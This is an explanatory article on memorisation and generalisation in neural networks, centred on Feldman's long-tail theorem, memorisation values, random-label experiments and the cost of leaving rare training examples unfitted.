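# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks: Feldman's long-tail theory and labels that cannot be inferred

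## Labels that can and cannot be inferred from the other examples

In machine learning, a program builds a model from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most studied case is classification, where each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog". A model generalises if it gives the right labels to inputs outside the examples. Memorisation means storing what particular examples contained, and machine-learning courses usually teach it as the opposite of generalisation. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that when rare kinds of example make up much of the data, a model that does not memorise will do worse on new data than it could. This long-tail theory depends on a distinction between labels that a learner could infer from the other examples and labels that it could not.

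Suppose one small training set labels numbers by parity: 14 even, 7 odd, 52 even, 31 odd, 88 even, 95 odd. Another lists office staff with their telephone extensions: Okafor 4417, Lindqvist 2096, Marchetti 7350, Haddad 5128, Novak 8863, Brandt 3701. If 52 is removed from the first set, a learner that finds the rule about the last digit from the other five examples will still label it correctly, and will be right about 1,046 as well. If Haddad is removed from the second set, the other five extensions give almost no help in predicting Haddad's. If no two people share an extension, those five rule out only five of the 10,000 four-digit extensions, so a guess has a one in 9,995 chance of being right.

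A label is inferable for a given learner if that learner can predict it from the other training examples. The label of 52 is inferable, but Haddad's extension is not. A task made up of labels that cannot be inferred is a memorisation task, because a model can reliably get an example right only by storing it.

The learner is the whole training procedure, which takes in the training set (the labelled examples) and returns a model. The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, which researchers estimate using examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A model that fits every training label, including wrong ones, interpolates the training set. A learner can interpolate both of the small sets above, with very different gaps.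 The parity rule makes no errors on training examples or new ones, so its gap is zero. A stored directory gets all six staff right but almost everybody else wrong, so its gap is almost 1.

### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation, relates the gap between training and test error to the flexibility of the class of models from which the learner chooses. If the class is too rigid to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data every model in it has a training error close to its test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, sum up this guarantee as "what you see is what you get". The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labels.

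Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how flexible image-recognition networks are. They took two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes), replaced every training label with a random class, and trained the networks with the usual procedure and settings. The networks fitted the labels even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The figures below, in per cent, are for networks of the Inception design without regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting arbitrary data).

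| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.09 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |

The networks trained on random labels did about as well on test images as guessing, which would score 0.1 per cent on ImageNet and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Fitting random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting true ones, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay that looks back on the experiment about ten years later. An ImageNet network with both dropout and weight decay, two common regularisers, still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels.

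Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. At intermediate levels, then, the same network learned the pattern in the intact labels and memorised the corrupted ones. This is awkward for the classical account because the model class and training procedure were the same throughout, so neither can by itself explain why the gap between training and test error is modest on true labels and very large on random ones.

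Ordinary datasets contain wrong labels too. Feldman points out that deep networks typically reach 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on their training data even where their test accuracy is between 50 and 80 per cent, and training accuracy that high means that they have fitted mislabelled images. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that if label noise makes even the best possible model wrong on a fraction q of new examples, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q between its training and test error. This holds however much data the model has seen, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller gap. Feldman set out to explain why the training procedures that practitioners have tuned for accuracy on new images fit wrong labels, when the classical advice would be to leave them unfitted because they give no information about other images.

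### Measuring the memorisation of one label

To do so he needed a measure that applies to a single example. Train many models on the full training set S, train many more on S with example i taken out, and compare how often the two groups give example i its label:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i]

Here A is the learner, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and h is the model that training returns. The formula gives the label's memorisation value. It uses probabilities because two training runs on the same data can return different models, for example if they start from different random weights. In the small sets above, the value is 0 for the number 52 if the learner finds the parity rule from the other five examples, and about 0.9999 for Haddad if the learner stores the directory. Some invented probabilities for photographs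 illustrate less extreme cases.

| Training example | Probability of its label, trained with it | Probability of its label, trained without it | Memorisation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner from the side, label "plane" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Biplane from directly below, label "plane" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Cat, label "truck" by mistake | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| The same cat, with a strongly regularised learner | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

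The airliner resembles hundreds of other training images, so leaving it out changes nothing. The biplane and the cat have nearly the same value because the learner would not have guessed either label from the other examples, although the biplane's label is correct and the cat's is wrong. The value in the last row is low because the learner did not fit the wrong label, so a low value does not always mean that an example is easy.

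Feldman counts a label as memorised when its memorisation value exceeds some fixed constant, for instance 0.5. By the definition of this value, the error rate on example i after training with it equals the error rate after training without it, minus the memorisation value. The learner gets the biplane wrong 85 per cent of the time when trained without it, so it can fit the biplane every time only if the memorisation value is 0.85. Feldman and Zhang (2020) write in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that memorising is the only way to fit a label that the rest of the dataset does not predict. Interpolation is different from memorisation. The parity learner interpolates but memorises nothing, while the ImageNet network trained on random labels memorised nearly all of them but fell about 5 per cent short of interpolation.

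Taken over the whole training set, the memorisation values average out to the generalisation gap. To see why, replace each probability of being right with one minus the probability of being wrong. The memorisation value of example i becomes the error on i of models trained without it, minus the error on i of models trained with it. Now average over all n examples and over random draws of the training set. The subtracted part is the expected training error, by definition. In the other part, each example meets a model that has never seen it. Since all the examples come independently from the same source, each one is as good as a fresh test example for that model, and this part is the expected test error after training on n − 1 examples. Hence:

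average memorisation value = expected test error (n − 1 examples) − expected training error (n examples)

Feldman states this as a lemma, although the printed version has the two terms reversed, which would make the average negative. The missing example has little effect on the test error, typically less than 1/n according to Feldman.

Under the identity, the last column of the random-label table gives estimates of average memorisation. For ImageNet they are 0.95 with random labels and 0.40 with true ones, and for CIFAR-10 they are 0.90 and 0.14. These estimates are rough because the identity concerns averages over many training sets and the experiment used one. The value for random CIFAR-10 labels cannot exceed 0.90, since a model that has never seen an image still guesses its random label correctly one time in ten. The 0.40 for ImageNet with true labels is more surprising. A network that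 labels almost all of its training images correctly, but only 60 per cent of new ones, must on average owe 40 points of its training accuracy to having seen the particular image it is labelling. The average does not show which images are memorised, and for that reason Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in their survey *SoK*, object to the older practice of defining memorisation as the gap between training and test accuracy.

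### Inferable by which learner, from which data

Under the definition, whether a label can be inferred depends on the learner, the other examples, and how much certainty is required.

Whether a label can be inferred depends on the learner, because a pattern may exist that the learner cannot find. Suppose the office computes each extension from the person's name with a secret cipher. Anyone with the key can infer every entry, but to a learner without it the extensions look random. Feldman makes the same point with pseudo-random functions, which are simple to compute but which no learner with a realistic amount of computing time can predict. The ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues give a more ordinary example. When they added dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the images), training accuracy fell from 99.53 to 92.18 per cent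 and test accuracy rose from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent. By the identity above, average memorisation fell from 0.40 to about 0.14. Of that 25-point fall, 18 points came from labels that the improved learner could now predict, and the rest came from leaving labels unfitted.

Whether a label can be inferred also depends on the other examples. A learner can infer the label of a biplane seen from below if the training set has nine others like it, but the label is hard to infer if that biplane is the only one. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation plays a much smaller role on MNIST (handwritten digits) than on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). They link the difference to MNIST's low variety and its many examples per class.

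A label can also be partly inferable. If everyone in the sales department has an extension that begins with 44, the learner knows half of a new salesperson's number and guesses right one time in 100. Feldman measures the remaining uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely label, given all the other examples. This is zero for the parity of 52 once the learner has the rule, 0.99 for the salesperson and nearly 1 for Haddad. He proves that a learner's expected error on such a training example is at least this uncertainty minus the example's expected memorisation value. With two equally likely labels the uncertainty is 0.5, so a learner whose memorisation values never exceed 0.2 must get such examples wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, even though they were in its training set. Whether those errors also reduce its accuracy on new data depends on whether the labels help it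 predict new examples.

### Facts, rare examples and noise

Haddad's extension, the biplane and the mislabelled cat all have high memorisation values, but their stored labels affect the model's later predictions differently. Discussions of memorisation often treat the three alike.

Haddad's extension is an arbitrary fact that doesn't help predict anyone else's number, but people will ask for it again, so a directory needs to retain it. The biplane's label is useful beyond that one photograph, because new photographs of biplanes from below will turn up and a model that has stored this one is more likely to label them correctly. The cat's label, "truck", is noise. Repeating it is useless, and applying it to other cats does harm.

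Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study arbitrary facts in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a random list of numbers. With probability 1 − ε its label, +1 or −1, follows a hidden rule that is the same for all inputs, and with probability ε a coin toss decides it. The learner does not know which labels are which. Half of the tossed labels agree with the rule by luck, so at ε = 0.2 one training label in ten contradicts it. As Farné and colleagues acknowledge, the learner sees exactly what it would see in the textbook model of label noise. However, they score the model both on new inputs, where the rule applies, and on the coin-toss examples themselves, where it must return the tossed label. This changes which learners do well, because stronger regularisation can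 improve accuracy on the rule while damaging recall of the facts, which would be worthwhile if the tossed labels were errors.

Feldman's theory concerns the confusion between rare examples and noise. He models the data as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that share a label, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. When a training set contains exactly one example from a group, the learner cannot tell whether the group is merely uncommon, so that more of its members will appear in the test data, or so rare that none will. If that example is mislabelled, the learner has no reason to reject the label unless it has a better guess. When a group has many examples, the learner can infer the correct label of a mislabelled one from the others, as with one mislabelled cat among thousands of cats. Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label is then unnecessary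 and can be harmful.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing theory for not separating valid but atypical examples from noise, and call for training methods that do. They cite proposed tests, such as checking whether separately trained models agree about an example. Feldman's argument does not rule out such tests. In the basic version of his model, inputs have no features, so the learner can use only the number of times it has seen each one, whereas a real photograph may be visibly corrupt. How much such clues help is an empirical question. But the three cases are distinct even if a learner cannot tell them apart, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

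### What label memorisation does not measure

Public discussion of memorisation is mostly about language models that reproduce their training text word for word. This differs from label memorisation, and either can occur without the other. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) mentions that researchers could extract the entire MIT software licence from the language model GPT-2. The licence may occur thousands of times in the training data, so GPT-2 could still reproduce it if one copy were deleted, and the memorisation value of that copy is close to zero. Conversely, a classifier may have memorised that a certain photograph shows a plane without being able to reproduce any of the photograph. Word-for-word output also does not prove that a model has stored the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces "cat cat cat", which it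 could do by continuing the repetition. For text, researchers therefore also use counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes this measure, which compares a model's accuracy on a passage with and without that passage in training.

Overfitting usually means the stage of training at which performance on unseen data gets worse after having improved. It describes the whole model, whereas a memorisation value describes a single example, and memorising that example can improve performance on unseen data, as with the biplane. Usynin and colleagues conclude that memorisation and overfitting are distinct and report that memorisation usually begins first.

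A high memorisation value also does not mean that the image is easy for the network to store. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared Feldman's values on CIFAR-100 with how accurately a network can learn a random label for each image. Feldman's values had two peaks, the random-label accuracies followed a single bell-shaped curve, and the two did not correlate. A network can learn a random label only by storing it, so the random-label test measures how well the network stores labels. Feldman's value is high only when the network fits a true label that it would have missed without training on that image, so it depends on what the network can learn from the rest of the dataset.

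## Feldman's theorem on the cost of not fitting rare examples

Memorising the label of a biplane photographed from below improves accuracy only if the learner later sees other biplanes from that angle. Feldman calculated how much accuracy a learner should expect to lose for each such label it doesn't fit. He proved the result for an artificial setting in which inputs have no features, then extended it to data such as photographs, in a 2019 preprint that appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2020.

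### A world of unrelated points

The artificial world contains N possible inputs, called points, and no point resembles any other. A learner can therefore recognise a point it has seen before, but it cannot generalise from one point to another. Each point can stand for a kind of thing, such as "biplane from below", that always looks the same.

A learning problem in this world arises in three steps.

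1. Each point receives a frequency. Feldman starts from a list π of N numbers, draws one number from the list for each point, independently of the others, and divides all the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The frequency D(x) is the probability that a new example is the point x.
2. Each point receives a label. The labels come from a distribution F over all the ways of labelling the points, and this draw does not depend on the frequencies.
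3. The learner receives n examples, drawn independently according to the frequencies, with their correct labels.

The learner may have access to π and F, but not to the frequency of each point. F determines whether labels can be inferred, and the theorem covers both cases. If F gives every point a random label, the problem is pure memorisation. If F contains only a few simple rules, the learner can infer most labels from a handful of examples.

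Feldman measures the test error averaged over steps 1 and 2 and compares it with the optimum, the lowest error that any learner could reach. Standard theory usually compares a learner with the best model in some fixed class or with a perfect predictor. Here the optimum can be far from zero, since even the best learner has to guess the label of a point it has never seen if nothing else predicts that label.

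### What a single sighting reveals

One of Feldman's examples uses a list with only two frequencies. With n = 50,000, half of the total probability belongs to 25,000 points of frequency 1/n, and the other half to 1.25 billion points of frequency 1/n². Feldman calls the more frequent points atypical and the rarer ones outliers. An atypical point appears in the training set once on average, while a given outlier appears in about one training set in 50,000.

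An atypical point appears exactly once in the training set with probability about 0.37, so the set contains about 9,200 atypical singletons. Any particular outlier is very unlikely to appear, but there are so many outliers that about 25,000 do. The learner therefore has about 34,200 singletons, of which 27 per cent are atypical. Each appears once, with one label, and nothing in the data distinguishes the atypical points from the outliers.

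Getting an atypical point right instead of wrong reduces the test error by 1/n, while getting an outlier right reduces it by only 1/n². A learner that could tell them apart would store the atypical labels and ignore the outliers. If it guessed between two equally likely labels for every outlier, it would lose about 0.0005 percentage points of accuracy. A learner that cannot tell them apart loses 9.2 points if it guesses on all the singletons, so it should store every label, even though 73 per cent of them will almost certainly never be useful.

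### The theorem and its derivation

For a general list of frequencies, the learner needs to know how frequent a point is likely to be, given that it has appeared ℓ times. If the point has frequency α, the probability that it fills ℓ particular places in the training set and none of the other n − ℓ is α^ℓ(1 − α)^(n−ℓ). By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply the prior weight of each possible frequency by this factor. The average frequency under the new weights is

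τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

where E is the average over the frequencies that a single point can have after the division in step 1.

This formula is not quite exact, because Feldman's proof treats the relative frequencies of the other points as independent of α, and they may not be when there are few points. For example, suppose there are three points and each draws 1 or 10. If one point has exactly a third of the total, the other two must have equal frequencies, though in general they can differ. With thousands of points and no dominant frequency, the total in step 1 varies little and the formula is a close approximation.

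Now fix a training set and consider the model h that the learner returns. Its test error is a sum over all N points, in which each point contributes the probability that h mislabels it times the frequency of the point. Once the training set is fixed, labels and frequencies are independent of each other, because they came from separate draws, and h depends on neither except through the training set. The average of each product is therefore the product of the averages. For a point seen ℓ times, the average frequency is τ_ℓ and the correct label is the one in the training set. This gives

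expected error = Σ τ_ℓ × U_ℓ + error on unseen points

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, …, n, and U_ℓ is the expected number of distinct points that appear ℓ times and that h mislabels.

To minimise the sum, a learner has to fit every training example. To minimise the last term, it has to give each unseen point its most likely label. It can do both at once, because in this world fitting one point has no effect on the predictions for any other. A learner that does both is optimal, and any other learner satisfies

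expected error ≥ optimum + Σ τ_ℓ × U_ℓ

This is Feldman's Theorem 2.3. It holds for every training set, not only on average, and becomes an equality when the learner makes the best guesses on unseen points. The optimal learner does not need to know π, since it fits every training example whatever the frequencies are.

For singletons the multiplier is the cost per unfitted singleton:

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

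The denominator, multiplied by nN, is the expected number of singletons. The numerator, multiplied by the same factor, is the expected sum of their frequencies. Points much rarer than 1/n add little to the numerator because their frequencies are small, and points much more frequent than 1/n add little to either because they almost never appear exactly once.

The theorem is about fitting singletons, which requires memorisation only when their labels cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. If such a label is equally likely to be any of ten, a learner whose memorisation values never exceed 0.5 must misfit the singleton at least 40 per cent of the time. Each such singleton therefore adds at least 0.4τ₁ to the theorem's lower bound on the learner's error. Differential privacy limits memorisation values in this way.

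If a point appears more than once in the training set, removing one copy leaves another that still shows the label. The argument about memorisation therefore focuses on singletons, although in the theorem every unfitted point adds to the error.

### Zipf's law with 50,000 points

Feldman's main numerical example uses Zipf's law, under which the i-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. He takes N = n = 50,000.

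The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.40, so the i-th point has frequency 1/(11.40 i). In 50,000 draws, its expected count is 50,000/(11.40 i), or about 4,387/i. This is about 4,387 for the most frequent point, 1 for point number 4,387, and 0.088 for the last point.

A point with expected count c appears exactly once with probability close to c·e^(−c). To add this up over all the points, replace the sum by an integral. Since i = 4,387/c, there are about 4,387 dc/c² points with an expected count between c and c + dc. Then, with c running from 0.088 upwards,

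number of singletons ≈ 4,387 ∫ e^(−c)/c dc ≈ 4,387 × 1.942 ≈ 8,520

which is 17 per cent of the training set. The combined frequency of these singletons comes from the same integral with an extra factor c/n:

combined frequency ≈ (4,387/n) ∫ e^(−c) dc ≈ 4,387 × 0.916 / 50,000 ≈ 8.0 per cent

Dividing the combined frequency by the number of singletons gives τ₁ ≈ 0.47/n. This is about half of 1/n, the observed frequency of a point seen once in n draws, because this world has many more rare points than common ones, so a typical singleton is a rare point that happened to appear.

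A learner that guesses among ten equally likely labels on all the singletons is wrong on 90 per cent of them, which adds 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2 percentage points of test error. With two labels, guessing adds 4.0 points. The optimal learner also makes errors, because it has to guess on points it has never seen. A new example is unseen with probability 17 per cent, so its test error is 15.3 per cent with ten labels and 8.5 per cent with two.

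| Test error, per cent | Ten labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum: fit everything, guess on unseen points | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Extra error from guessing on singletons too | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Total | 22.6 | 12.5 |

The cost is unevenly distributed among the singletons, as splitting the integrals by frequency shows.

| Frequency of the point | Share of all singletons | Share of the cost of leaving singletons unfitted |
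|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5/n | 71% | 34% |
| From 0.5/n to 2/n | 26% | 51% |
| Above 2/n | 3% | 15% |

About a quarter of the singletons account for half of the added error from not fitting singletons. The large majority are so rare that fitting any one of them barely reduces error, but a learner that skipped singletons at random would miss the valuable ones at the same rate as the rest.

The extra error from not fitting rare examples also depends on how much of the tail the training set covers. Under a Zipf distribution over only 5,000 points with ten labels, guessing on singletons adds 7.9 percentage points of error with 10,000 training examples and 3.3 with 50,000. With 500,000 it adds practically none, because even the rarest point then appears about 11 times. More data removes the need to memorise only if the tail ends. If larger datasets keep adding new kinds of rare example, they will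 also keep adding new singletons.

### Singletons that cost almost nothing

A training set can contain many singletons that are safe to ignore. Suppose again that n = 50,000, and that half of the probability belongs to points that are each expected to appear at least 26 times. The other half belongs to points so rare that each has at most one chance in 100,000 of appearing. About half of the training examples will be singletons, a far larger share than under Zipf's law, but Feldman proves that τ₁ is then at most 1/n². A learner that misfits all 25,000 singletons therefore loses at most 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. The learner can be nearly certain that any point appearing exactly once is an outlier.

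The two cases differ in how much probability is on points with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total probability of the points with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. In the Zipf example, those points have about 16 per cent of the probability, so the lower bound is about 0.03/n. The exact value is about fifteen times larger, and Feldman did not try to find the best constants. The bound is useful because it applies to any list of frequencies.

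The training set contains evidence about which case holds. By the definition of τ₁, and for large n, τ₁ is close to 2 × (points seen twice) / (n × points seen once). The Zipf training set should contain about 2,010 points seen twice and 8,520 seen once, which again gives 0.47/n. When the distribution has a gap around 1/n, almost no point appears exactly twice. A learner can therefore estimate the average benefit of fitting a singleton, but it cannot tell which singletons are worth fitting. The average is harder to estimate for photographs, because someone must first decide which photographs count as examples of the same thing.

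### Why minimising a standard bound leaves singletons unfitted

The classical way to decide how closely to fit the training data is to minimise an upper bound on the test error, made up of the training error and a penalty for the model's flexibility. Feldman applies several such bounds to the two-frequency setting described above, with two equally likely labels, and none leads to the right choice.

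Bounds that make no assumption about how frequent the inputs are cannot show that one learner is better than another, because they must hold even if all 1.25 billion points are equally likely. In that case a learner with 50,000 examples has seen almost none of the points it will be tested on, and its error is about 50 per cent whatever it does with the training set.

Other bounds depend on the training set. One uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the given inputs. Another uses leave-one-out stability, which measures how much the prediction on an example changes when that example is removed. In both bounds, memorising one more point adds at least about 1/n to the penalty. Fitting a singleton instead of guessing its label reduces the expected training error by only 1/(2n), because the guess is right half the time. The bound therefore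 rises with every singleton the learner fits. By the same calculation, a point seen three times is worth fitting, since this reduces the expected training error by 3/(2n).

The bound is correct, but it must also hold in the worst case, where every singleton is an outlier and fitting it gains nothing. A learner that minimises the bound acts as if the worst case were true, and in the two-frequency world it loses the 9.2 points computed earlier. Only an assumption about the frequencies, such as the list π, can justify a different choice.

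A theory can also fail by assuming that the learner knows too much. If the learner knows the exact frequency of each point, it can leave every outlier unfitted with almost no increase in error, so a theory built on that assumption cannot explain why good learners fit outliers. Comparing learners with a perfect predictor is also a problem. The lowest achievable error in this world is about 34 per cent, so a bound that overstates the error by a factor of two gives 68 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin.

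### Wrong labels

So far every training label has been correct. To allow for errors, Feldman takes the training labels from a second labelling, which may differ from the true one. Each singleton then has a margin, which is the probability that its observed label is correct, given all the data, minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. The expected error exceeds the optimum by at least τ₁ times the sum, over all singletons, of the margin times the probability that the model does not predict the observed label.

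The printed definition mistakenly takes the smaller of zero and the difference of the probabilities. It should take the larger, because the smaller would make every term in the sum zero or negative and the theorem trivial.

Suppose that there are ten labels, that nothing else predicts the label of a singleton, and that each training label has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by one of the ten at random. An observed label is then correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.8. In the Zipf example, guessing on the singletons now adds 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.8 points to the error. The optimal learner still fits all of them, including the 18 per cent with wrong labels. It cannot identify the wrong labels, and each observed label is 41 times as likely to be correct as any given alternative.

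Li and colleagues list a low noise rate among the assumptions of the theory, but the theorem itself requires a weaker condition. If 70 per cent of the labels were replaced at random, an observed label would still be correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a guess, so fitting singletons would still help. The margin would be only 0.3, so the benefit would be much smaller. A low noise rate matters more for real networks, where a wrong label can also affect the predictions for other inputs.

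The advantage of fitting a singleton can disappear if the learner can already guess its label well from other examples. Suppose that there are two labels, that the other examples make "bird" 95 per cent likely for some singleton, and that one training label in ten is wrong. If the observed label is "plane", the probability that it is correct is only 32 per cent, so the learner should not fit it. Nor should the learner fit a mislabelled point if its other occurrences have the correct label. With noisy labels, the optimal learner therefore does not fit every training label, but it still memorises singletons. Feldman argues that standard benchmarks contain few label errors, mostly on atypical examples, and that this is why practitioners have come to use procedures that memorise aggressively.

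### From repeated points to photographs

Two photographs are almost never identical, so a training photograph will almost never come up again as a test example. The basic theorem therefore has no practical consequence for photographs. As Feldman points out, changing any trained model's answers on only the training photographs would leave its test error the same. Fitting a photograph can matter only if it changes the predictions for similar ones.

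Feldman therefore replaces each point with a subpopulation. The subpopulations don't overlap, and their frequencies come from the list π as before. He then adds a condition on the learner called coupling. Suppose a subpopulation has one example in the training set. Over many training runs, the learner's predictions on that example form a distribution, and so do its predictions on new members of the subpopulation. The learner has coupling λ₁ if these two distributions differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of labels. When λ₁ = 1, the two distributions are the same. Feldman defines λ_ℓ similarly for subpopulations with ℓ training examples.

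Under this condition the theorem carries over, with λ_ℓτ_ℓ in place of τ_ℓ. This version is exact for a learner that is certain to misfit the examples in question, but it slightly overstates the guaranteed error for other learners. If a learner misfits a singleton with probability p, the definition guarantees an error of only p − (1 − λ₁) on the rest of the subpopulation, which is less than λ₁p. For example, a learner with λ₁ = 0.5 could get a training photograph wrong half the time and still get every other photograph in the subpopulation right. The correction is small when the coupling is strong. For a learner that guesses among ten labels and has λ₁ = 0.95, the guaranteed error on the subpopulation is 0.85 instead of 0.855.

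Nearest-neighbour classification is the simplest learner with coupling. It gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to any outsider, a single stored example determines the prediction for its whole subpopulation, and λ₁ = 1. The coupling comes from the geometry of the data, since the algorithm makes no reference to subpopulations.

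Feldman also proves coupling for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results, when each input contains very many numbers. He assumes that members of the same subpopulation point in similar directions and that different subpopulations are nearly perpendicular. A linear classifier trained in the usual way is a weighted sum of its training examples. Examples from other subpopulations therefore contribute almost nothing to a singleton's score, so the classifier must put substantial weight on the singleton itself to fit it with a reasonable margin. Because a new member of the same subpopulation points in a similar direction, that weight pushes its score the same way.

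The conditions are hard to meet. In Feldman's example, where each subpopulation fills a ball around a random centre, on the order of n² dimensions are sufficient for n examples. For 50,000 examples that is about 2.5 billion dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The result shows that coupling can arise in a learner that does not simply look up neighbours, but it does not cover any network in use. For deep networks, Feldman argues by analogy, on the grounds that their last layer behaves in some respects like both of these learners. Feldman and Zhang later looked for the effect directly in trained image classifiers.

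The theorem is also only a lower bound on the error. It bounds the error that comes from not fitting singletons, but doesn't show that any practical learner can fit them and do well. *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, by Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, tries to address this limitation with a small continuous example with two classes. The positive class forms one cluster, with most of the negative class in a cluster on one side of it and a minority of the negatives in a cluster on the other. A linear classifier can draw only one boundary, so it misclassifies the minority cluster, and its error stays near half of the minority's share of the negative class, however far apart the clusters are. If a tenth of the negatives are in the minority, that is 5 per cent. A classifier that models three clusters can bring its error close to zero.

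This example proves that a model needs enough flexibility to represent rare groups, but it is weaker evidence about memorisation. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the minority cluster would have about 50 members, so a model could infer each member's label from the others' labels. The example resembles Feldman's case only when the minority is so small that about one of its members appears in the training set.

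### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem depends on the learner not knowing the frequencies of the subpopulations, and real learners sometimes know more about them than the learner in Feldman's model. For example, a learner with a large pool of unlabelled photographs could count how often each kind occurs. If the pool were 100 times the size of the training set, an atypical subpopulation would appear in it about 100 times, and an outlier perhaps once or never. The learner could then stop storing the labels of outliers. It would still have to memorise the labels of atypical examples, because the pool contains no labels.

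The separation of the subpopulations matters too. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) shows this for diffusion models, which learn from training images with different amounts of noise added, and generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The error at each noise level splits up as in Feldman's theorem, with the same multipliers τ_ℓ. With little noise, the subpopulations remain distinct and τ₁ stays large. With a lot of noise, they become hard to tell apart and merge, and their frequencies add up. For example, ten subpopulations of frequency 0.3/n, most of which would be missing from the training set or appear once, become one of frequency 3/n. The tail gets lighter, τ₁ falls, and the model can ignore individual training images.

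Shah and colleagues used this to design a training method that, at high noise levels, replaces each image with one fixed noisy copy. With 300 photographs of faces, the share of generated images that they classed as copies of training images fell from 48 to 30 per cent, while a standard measure of image quality improved slightly. With 3,000 photographs, copying was already rare and the method made little difference. The experiment concerns reproducing images rather than memorising labels, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete analysis of the method. But the argument about merging also applies to labels, because whether a photograph is a singleton depends on how finely the learner divides up its inputs.

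Subpopulations can also share parts, in which case fitting a rare example may reduce the expected error by more than τ₁. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed linear models in which each input combines a few features out of a very large number, some common and some rare. Most training examples contain at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned the weights of the common features, it can learn a rare feature's weight from a single example that contains no other rare feature. It can then predict correctly for an input that combines two rare features, even if they never appeared together in training. In Feldman's model, each such combination would be a separate subpopulation with no training examples, and the learner could only guess.

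They found a similar effect in neural networks trained to add up the values shown in three small images. Some characters appeared only once in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately before adding gave correct sums for new inputs with two such characters, if they had memorised the training set. Networks did much worse if strong regularisation had kept them from memorising, or if they processed the three images as a single picture. How much memorising an example helps therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as on the data.

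The requirement that each subpopulation has a single label is easier to relax. If 30 per cent of a group's members had a different label from the rest, the label of one example would predict the others less reliably, much as it would with label noise, so fitting that example would help less but would still help. Feldman does not prove a general theorem for overlapping groups, but he argues that the basic reasoning still holds, because seeing one member of a group still raises the group's expected frequency.

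The size of the effect depends most on the assumption that a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Li and colleagues put the share the theory needs at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the dataset. As evidence that such tails exist, Feldman cites an object-detection benchmark in which human annotators had recorded finer categories within each class, and classification problems with more than 10,000 labels, many of which have few examples. He adds that the subpopulations relevant to a network need not match any human category, since they depend on the features the network has learned. Nobody can therefore determine their frequencies just by inspecting a dataset, and the 7 points in the Zipf example illustrate how large the effect can be but are not an estimate for any real image collection.

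## Why labels that cannot be inferred cannot be compressed

Feldman's theorem gives the accuracy a learner loses by not fitting a singleton's label. But to fit the label, the model has to store it in its parameters. Information theory measures how much space a set of labels needs, which depends on how much the labels help to predict one another.

### Bits, entropy and redundancy

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions narrow eight equally likely possibilities down to one, so picking one of eight takes three bits, and picking one of ten takes log₂10 ≈ 3.32. When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes take more bits than common ones. The average is the entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the basic measure of information:

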